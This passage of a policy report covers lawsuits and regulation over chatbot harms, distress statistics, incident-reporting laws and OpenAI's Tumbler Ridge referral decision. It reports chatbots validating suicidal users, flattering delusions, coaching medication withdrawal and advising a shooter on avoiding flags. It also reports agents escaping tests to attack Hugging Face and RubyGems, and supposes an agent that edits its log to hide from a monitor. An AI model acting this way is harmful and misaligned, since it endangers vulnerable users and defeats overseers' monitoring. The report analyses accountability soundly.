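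Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and put itself up for sale. In a statement quoted in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were therefore part of its explanation, but the company also had serious trouble earning revenue, and the statement doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

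### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, and they produced chat logs that they say show it validating his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies responsibility and, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT.

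OpenAI also disputes the family's account. It says Adam had thought about suicide for years, looked for advice elsewhere, and got around ChatGPT's safeguards by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. It adds that ChatGPT told him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. An encyclopedia article, *Raine v. OpenAI*, summarises these arguments.

Both sides could be quoting the transcript accurately, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give a harmful answer in the next. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT often detected that something was wrong, and the dispute is about whether it should have continued the conversation. Adam's history makes it harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death, but it doesn't refute the complaint about design, because a service used by hundreds of millions of people will have some users who are already suicidal.

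In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others so one court could manage them together. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Grouping lets lawyers collect documents and question witnesses once for all the cases. But the judge put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over, and barred discovery motions in the meantime. The Raines had sued more than two months before most of the others and now had to wait with them.

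Judge Ethan Schulman, who took over the group of lawsuits, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

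### The suits of November 2025 and later

The seven plaintiffs who asked the court to group the cases had filed their suits in early November 2025. Four suits concern people who died: Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joseph Ceccanti, 48. The other three plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, sued over harm to themselves. In all four death cases, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). These are civil suits, but the plaintiffs argue that breaking this criminal law made OpenAI automatically negligent.

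Their joint petition blames ChatGPT's memory, which stores intimate details, along with its humanlike mannerisms, flattery, pressure to keep talking and constant availability. A developer could change most of these features separately. Memory is a product setting, for instance, while flattery comes largely from training. That makes the complaint more useful than a general claim that chatbots are dangerous, because engineers could switch off one feature and see whether the answers improve.

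Later lawsuits also allege harm to people who never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and convinced him that she was trying to kill him. Her estate filed a separate suit in California state court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his estate's case as a duplicate of hers, reasoning that ChatGPT's role in her death might not match its role in his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling allowed both cases to continue but didn't decide whether either claim was true.

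The allegations vary widely in strength. James Gates sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him, but prosecutors had dropped their case against her that April for lack of evidence. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported a November suit against Google alleging that its chatbot Gemini had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

On 14 October, eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main accusation as making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. This accusation may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state can compare what OpenAI said with what it knew, without showing why a particular person died. If these cases reach discovery, they could therefore reveal more about the company's internal warnings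 than about what happened to any user.

### The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product

Much depends on whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside those rules and require the families to prove carelessness. It made a similar argument in Florida, where it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It also said that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

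The rules on injury also affect which harms courts hear about. According to Mondaq, a New York federal court dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because state law required a physical injury. Someone who loses a marriage or a job during a chatbot-fuelled delusion could face the same obstacle in a state with that rule. Court records may therefore overrepresent deaths and omit cases of dependence and delusion that end without physical injury.

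### What the companies changed

Duffy reports that Character.AI and OpenAI added safety measures after the suits began, including some for young users. The table compares several changes with what came before.

| Outside event | Later change | Evidence of a link | Work or pressure before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | In October 2025 the company announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s | Circumstantial, though the change closely matches the complaint | A wave of similar suits followed Garcia's |
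| The Raines sue OpenAI, August 2025 | OpenAI announces safety improvements | Fairly strong for the announcement, weaker for what it contained | OpenAI had published research on emotional reliance in March |
| The same suit | OpenAI updates GPT-5 and publishes estimates of users in distress, October 2025 | Circumstantial | The same research, and press reports on delusions |
| Seven more families and users sue OpenAI, November 2025 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 13 February 2026 | Weak, because it rests on timing alone | OpenAI had already removed the model once, in August 2025 |

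Character.AI made the most drastic change. It removed a central function of its service for everyone under 18 instead of adjusting how the characters answered. The company acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology but didn't name Garcia's suit. She had filed it a year earlier, so other suits, bad publicity and government pressure may have mattered as much. Even so, the company probably wouldn't have cut off a use popular with its young customers without outside pressure.

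The history of GPT-4o shows that pending lawsuits don't necessarily make a developer act quickly. OpenAI brought the model back in August 2025 because subscribers protested, and kept it in ChatGPT for another six months while families sued over it. Wan was using GPT-4o in January 2026. OpenAI removed it the day after she died, before anyone had found her, so her death can't have been the reason. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention.

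If Wan's parents' allegations are right, restoring GPT-4o led to serious harm that no one could have learned about from the protest, because she had no reason to complain publicly about advice she was still following.

### How many users were in distress?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published three estimates of distress among ChatGPT users. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* gives each as a share of weekly users. According to the plaintiffs' petition, over 700 million people used ChatGPT each week in August 2025, so the shares can be roughly converted into numbers of people.

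| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, out of 700 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 490,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.05 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.05 million |

Adding the rows together could count one person three times. The rows also count signs in text, not diagnoses. A novelist writing a character's delusions might be counted by mistake, and someone in danger who asks only about homework would be missed.

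Even a small error rate can greatly distort percentages this low. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just 1 in 2,000 healthy users for psychosis or mania, those false alarms would equal 0.05 percent of users, most of the 0.07 percent it reported. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. Georgetown Law found no detailed explanation of how the figures were produced, so outsiders can't tell which error is larger.

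The measured rate also depends on whether one counts users or messages. The Star (2025) reports that OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01 percent of messages, a seventh of the share of users. If the people affected sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages showed the signs. If they sent five times as many, it would be about one in 35. In either case, a monitor that examined a single message from one of these users would usually get one that looked normal.

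The figures can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, because people already in distress may turn to a chatbot that is available at night and costs little. OpenAI's trial with MIT did not settle this question either.

### Why did the figures appear in October?

OpenAI published the estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI had made similar improvements in the preceding weeks, but heise online noted that this time it also released figures on how many people discussed sensitive subjects.

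The size of the improvement depends on the test. The share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 percent on prompts about psychosis and from 77 to 91 percent on prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. When experts compared the new model with GPT-4o, they found that undesired answers fell less, by 39 to 52 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new mental health tests around cases its existing models had handled badly, so some of the gain may come from the choice of examples. The results are good evidence that OpenAI fixed many known failures, but they don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

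OpenAI hasn't said why it waited until October to publish estimates. The simplest explanation is that it had only just agreed with its experts on what to count. But its March 2025 research had already searched conversations for emotional cues, so it could probably have published at least a rough estimate of attachment months earlier. The timing suggests that the Raine suit and that summer's press reports gave OpenAI a reason to publish, and that the improved model let it do so with a favourable comparison. Internal records obtained in discovery could confirm or refute this.

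### What individual cases can prove

The main objection to relying on lawsuits is that a handful of terrible cases can't show how common a harm is or what caused it. According to the petition, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the US. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots didn't exist. That is about 6,800 people, many of whom would have left recent conversations on their accounts. A few dozen lawsuits can't show whether a chatbot adds hundreds of deaths to that total or prevents hundreds.

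Court filings are a poor basis for estimating how common chatbot harm is, but a single transcript, if genuine and complete, shows that the model gave a particular answer to a person in danger. Engineers can try the same conversation on a newer model to find out whether the fault remains. They don't need to know how many people have died before they fix it.

Some cases also offer better evidence of causation than others. In Wan's case, the transcript can be compared with a blood test that found the drug far below its usual therapeutic level, and with the medical examiner's finding that she died from her epilepsy. Her neurologist told The New York Times that he would not have considered reducing the medication. A court still has to decide how much ChatGPT's advice influenced her, but there is evidence for each step between the advice and her death. Habib's case depends on how the AI conversations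 affected a teenager's thinking, which is harder to document. His family says that a police investigation named the conversations as a contributing factor, but their account is weaker evidence than a published report that others could examine.

### Could the suits make chatbots worse?

Companies may also learn from litigation to write less down. In its complaint, the Wan family uses OpenAI's published Model Spec against the company. The document prohibits reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants, but gives lower authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the family argues in the complaint, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. A vaguer Model Spec would have given the family's lawyers less evidence. The eight states similarly cite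 OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack.

Staying silent also carries legal risks. The states accuse OpenAI of reassuring parents while it had reason to know of dangers, and a company that hid its research would look worse if the research came out in discovery. There isn't yet good evidence on whether legal risk pushes companies more toward disclosure or silence. OpenAI published a revised Model Spec two days after the Wan suit, but it must have prepared most of the text beforehand.

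Families and privacy advocates can also make conflicting demands on a developer. Habib's mother said that ChatGPT had 23 days to warn her and never did. To give such warnings reliably, a company would have to monitor private conversations and probably have people review the alerts. In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting "strangers" at outside firms review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

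The number of users involved makes this conflict harder to resolve. If 1.05 million people a week show possible signs of suicidal planning and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, OpenAI would need about 2,200 full-time reviewers. It would need fewer if they checked only the most urgent cases, but then a classifier's output would determine whose family receives a warning. A mistaken warning could be dangerous for a teenager whose parents are the source of the distress.

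Restrictions may also deprive people of help they get from chatbots. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. A complete ban on discussing prescriptions would prevent ChatGPT from planning a withdrawal like Wan's, but might also prevent it from telling someone not to stop taking a medicine without seeing a doctor. A narrower rule could forbid personal dosing plans and still allow urgent warnings and general information. Wan's transcript supports the narrower rule because the alleged fault was the plan and the reassurance that followed.

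The effects of ending open-ended chat on Character.AI are harder to judge. Nearly a third of US teenagers use chatbots daily, according to a Pew survey that Duffy cites, so some of those who lost access probably moved to another service. Others may have spent more time with friends, or lost something that had comforted them. The company could have surveyed its young users before the change and again some months later. Without such a comparison, it would know from its records that teenagers had stopped talking to its characters, but not whether they were better off.

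## What can regulators make developers disclose and change?

Regulators can make AI developers hand over documents, report certain incidents, and change or withdraw a product. They don't need an injured plaintiff, so they can act earlier than a court. But developers' answers and incident reports mostly stay confidential. The clearest product changes so far followed orders under older privacy and export laws, not the new AI safety laws.

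### Demands for information

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used its 6(b) power, which lets it compel answers for a broad study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC wanted to know how companies test their chatbots as companions and limit children's use of them, according to *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025). Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry* lists more specific questions, such as how long each age group spends with the chatbots and how often minors have sexually themed conversations with them. Companies could answer many of these from their own records, which outsiders can't see.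 Melissa Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that developers' own employees might have warned them about young users.

The FTC published its questions but has no duty to publish the answers, and a report could take years. It ordered a similar study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and published the results in September 2024. A report on chatbots that took as long would appear in 2029, when few of the models it described would still be in use.

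State attorneys general have mostly sent letters. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for knowingly harming children. That December, dozens wrote to 13 companies about flattering and delusional answers, asking them to handle such answers much as they handle security breaches, with published response times and notices to affected users. Attorneys general can't compel a reply with such a letter, but they can later sue.

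The FTC's 2026 investigation could lead to a case. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had begun the investigation earlier in the year. By 15 October the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as it confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). An unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said the FTC had requested records about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material.

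In the European Union, the AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first information requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies that received the first set, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

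By October, the AI Office was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the law generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official argued that the law could apply if a model escaped its test and affected the EU market.

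### Which incidents must developers report?

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. The table also includes deadlines from the EU's code of practice, which developers can choose to sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
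|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Much the same list, after amendments in 2026 | An incident that directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
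| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publicity | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Yearly reports by the state office | No duty to publish individual reports |
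| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Some news reports make the law sound narrower than it is. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) mentions only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, but National Law Review's summary includes the law's clause on deception, which doesn't require a victim.

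Suppose a San Francisco developer is testing an agent it hasn't released. The agent gets onto the internet, locks a Danish ferry company out of its booking system for two days, and edits its own activity log to hide this from the developer's monitor. The ferry company loses €4 million, but no one is injured.

Under the California and New York laws, only the edited log could make this incident reportable. The developer would have to decide whether the log showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and its lawyers could reasonably argue that it didn't. If a passenger had broken a wrist in the confusion on the quay, the case for reporting would be much stronger, even though the agent had behaved the same way. In the EU, the developer would probably have to report the loss as serious harm to property, unless the exemption for testing applied.

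Suppose that Piet, a retired bus driver in Ghent, tells a chatbot every night for five months that his neighbours are poisoning his food. The chatbot agrees. He almost stops eating and ends up in hospital.

The American laws would probably not cover this even if Piet lived in California. He has suffered an injury, but a chatbot that flatters its user in an ordinary conversation isn't out of its developer's control in the usual sense. The EU definition fits better because it includes serious harm to health that a system causes indirectly. But the developer can only report harm it knows about, so it would probably not file a report unless Piet or his family complained.

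*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) identifies a related weakness in draft guidance for the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk systems. The draft assumed that one system fails on one occasion, so it could miss harm that builds up over many interactions.

### The first reports

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face tested both sets of definitions. Californian officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

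*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. A less serious case had already shown how much discretion developers have over what they report. On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company also had not reported that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board.

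OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. Euractiv suggests the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The law doesn't clearly say how severe an incident must be to require a report, so the missing report doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

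No report filed under SB 53 is public. CalMatters (2025) explains that the law exempts these reports from public records requests and that the state may redact them even for lawmakers. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first yearly summary by 1 January 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's list of these summaries, shows none filed yet. Until the first summary is filed, outsiders can't tell whether developers have sent the state many reports or none.

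In November 2026, a panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed expanding the incident reporting rules and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The shorter deadline would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI publicly admitted its role the day after it found the connection. A broader definition of a reportable incident would have mattered more. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends including near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, which EU law doesn't currently require.

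### Italy's order against Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot made by Luka, a company in San Francisco. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' personal data immediately. The app had no effective way to keep children out, and the authority considered some of its answers unsuitable for them. It also found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using children's data.

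Luka later introduced age checks, which closely match the authority's complaint. This is strong evidence that the order changed the product, but the change only partly worked. When the authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025, it said the age checks still had several faults. It opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model.

Luka also removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, which upset many users, and restored it for existing customers the next month. The evidence that Italy's order caused the removal is circumstantial. The timing fits, but the order concerned Italians' data, and the removal also affected users in other countries.

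### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, directly regulates the design of companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

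Anyone can test whether a chatbot displays a reminder, but it's harder to check whether its response to suicidal thoughts works. From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. If the number falls, fewer users may be in danger, or the chatbot may have become worse at recognising those who are. Piet would not appear in the count because he never mentioned suicide.

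A second law, SB 1119, addresses part of this weakness by requiring independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Newsom signed it in September 2026. An auditor could use test conversations to check whether the chatbot notices danger when it should, which a count of referrals can't show.

SB 243 may already have influenced OpenAI, which added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec two weeks before the law took effect. But OpenAI did not name the law as a reason, and families were suing the company at the time.

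### Which changes followed an order?

Apart from the Replika case, the clearest binding intervention was the US government's suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. The suspension changed who could use the models, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic changed how they behave.

Developers made other changes after regulators questioned or warned them but did not require the changes. Character.AI announced an end to open-ended chat for minors the month after it received the FTC's questions, but it was also facing lawsuits. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced an internal framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models more quickly. The Commission had recently warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, but the researchers' disclosure about RubyGems had also embarrassed OpenAI that month. It is unclear from the timing whether the regulators or these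 other pressures mattered more.

Meta and OpenAI announced new limits on conversations about suicide a week before the FTC sent its orders, so the orders can't have caused the announcements. The companies may have expected the agency to act, since Holyoak had already called for a study.

The AI Office can now evaluate models itself, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. In October the office was still gathering information about the break-ins and had not announced a violation.

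California has no comparable emergency power. Newsom's panel proposed letting officials halt a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposal needs legislation.

The panel also wants licensed auditors to test models, and suggests the state could assign them to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the state chose the auditor, that auditor would be less likely to lose its next job over an unwelcome finding.

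### Does compulsion reveal more?

The case for compulsory disclosure is that developers otherwise decide what to leave out. A regulator can ask several companies the same questions, compare their answers, and request the records behind their public statements. According to a Euronews report cited by Hardwareluxx, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it considered their voluntary accounts of the break-ins insufficient.

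A reporting law also makes it easier to criticise a company for not reporting. OpenAI decided not to file a report on RubyGems, which would have been an ordinary choice about publicity without the EU rule. Because of the rule, people could ask the Commission whether the company had complied, and the Commission confirmed that it had received no report.

The main objection is that a legal duty can produce narrow answers. Lawyers have good reason to disclose only what the definition covers, particularly when a report might help someone sue. Under the EU's rules, a company may sometimes be safer not answering than answering candidly. Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system but can be fined if it answers and misleads the regulator. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August requests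 to model developers were called "Simple request for information". If the same rule applies to those requests, a cautious company might say as little as possible.

GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. That protection might encourage a company to report an incident before it knows the cause. But if it were too broad, a company could use a prompt report to avoid responsibility for harm it should have prevented.

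Secrecy about an incident is harder to justify once the developer has fixed the fault. Details of an unfixed security hole could help attackers, and a user's medical history should stay private. But other developers need to know how an incident happened so they can prevent the same kind. California's anonymised summaries may not tell them enough. So few companies build the most advanced models that a detailed account could identify the developer even without its name, and the state may remove the most useful details to prevent that.

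## Why do some warnings stop inside the company?

Some warnings stop because they don't meet the company's threshold for action. Others stop because nobody is responsible for the problem, the person who noticed it can't make the decision, or acting would slow growth, reduce privacy or take time. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to tell Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who killed eight people the following February. OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold, but people suing the company allege that executives overruled staff who wanted to call the police.

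### The warning before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and staff reviewed and banned it. She had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police before management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

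On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). Once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

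OpenAI gave its reasons in a statement reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said it would go to the police only if an account showed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and this account did not appear to show one. It added that unannounced police visits can be distressing and that reporting users raises privacy concerns.

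The details of what happened in June come from OpenAI and unnamed employees, though OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a warning it had failed to pass on. In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to hand over information about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

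The magazine Mother Jones has published some of the conversations. In one, ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the shooter on how to avoid being flagged, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). If these exchanges took place after June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers couldn't have seen them when they made their decision. The exchanges are better evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards failed than of what the reviewers knew.

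### The case for a high threshold

Dangerous users are so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are truly dangerous. A detector catches 99 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

true alerts = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false alerts = 999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. If the company forwarded every alert, police would have to look into about a million harmless people, including crime novelists and teenagers making bad jokes. Police would probably then stop taking the alerts seriously.

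Human review and further evidence greatly improve these odds. Suppose reviewers read each flagged conversation in context, keep 90 percent of the dangerous users and dismiss 99 percent of the harmless ones. Suppose investigators then study the remaining users' earlier conversations and linked accounts, and again keep 90 percent of the dangerous users but dismiss 98 percent of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share who are dangerous |
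|---|---|---|---|
| Automated alert | 990 | 1,000,000 | 0.1 percent |
| Human review | 891 | 10,000 | 8 percent |
| Further investigation | 802 | 200 | 80 percent |

The process misses 198 dangerous people. The last row is probably too optimistic, because the harmless users who get through the first review are the ones whose conversations look most alarming. If investigators could dismiss only half of these harmless users, about 14 percent of the people left would be dangerous.

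OpenAI uses similar stages. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context and pass a small number on for deeper investigation. Looking at more than one conversation is particularly important. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that only a pattern across several sessions can reveal a credible threat.

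How certain a company should be before it calls the police depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a user is dangerous, B the expected benefit of reporting a dangerous person, and C the harm of reporting a harmless one. Reporting does more good than harm when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 50 times C, the company should report anyone with more than about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. In the example, this means it should not forward automated alerts, but should report users who remain after the first human review.

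B is easy to overestimate because police can't always prevent an attack. Police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems, and had removed guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. A report from OpenAI might have led them to look at the household again, or might have changed nothing.

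The number of false alarms is therefore a good reason not to forward automated alerts. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI's decision, because staff had already read this user's conversations and found them serious enough for a ban. OpenAI also required the danger to be imminent, but the attack was eight months away, so there may have been no imminent plan to find in June, however dangerous she was.

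### Who decided not to call the police?

The people suing OpenAI dispute its explanation. Their complaints allege that its investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP. Thirty complaints filed on 2 September also allege that the global affairs team, which is led by Chris Lehane and handles public relations, overruled the investigators. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand (quoted in Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

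Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision or that investigators reported to him. Kwon said that he oversees both the investigators and the legal department, and that public relations plays no part in such decisions. Even if he is right and the arrangement works well, the investigators aren't independent, because their recommendations go to an executive who also oversees the company's lawyers and strategy.

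Privacy was part of the argument inside OpenAI. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some staff wanted the company to make more than its usual 15 to 30 police referrals a year, while its legal team defended users' privacy. British Columbia, which is also suing, points out that OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public (Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Canadian privacy law didn't require a report, so OpenAI could choose whether to make one.

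Both the threshold and the chain of command could have mattered. Investigators might have considered the threat credible while their superiors decided it wasn't imminent. Internal messages could show who made the final decision and whether the threshold was the real reason for it.

### How OpenAI changed its referral rules

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February. Justice minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes itself if OpenAI didn't do so very quickly, according to The Logic.

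Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Solomon that the company would have referred the account to police under its current rules. OpenAI could now consider a user an imminent risk even if they had not revealed a target, method and time. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on automated detectors' thresholds.

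The promise of direct contacts is strongly linked to the meeting, because O'Leary wrote that the ministers had asked for them. The looser referral rule is less clearly linked to it, because she dated that work to "several months ago", which would put it before the attack. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked for the exact date.

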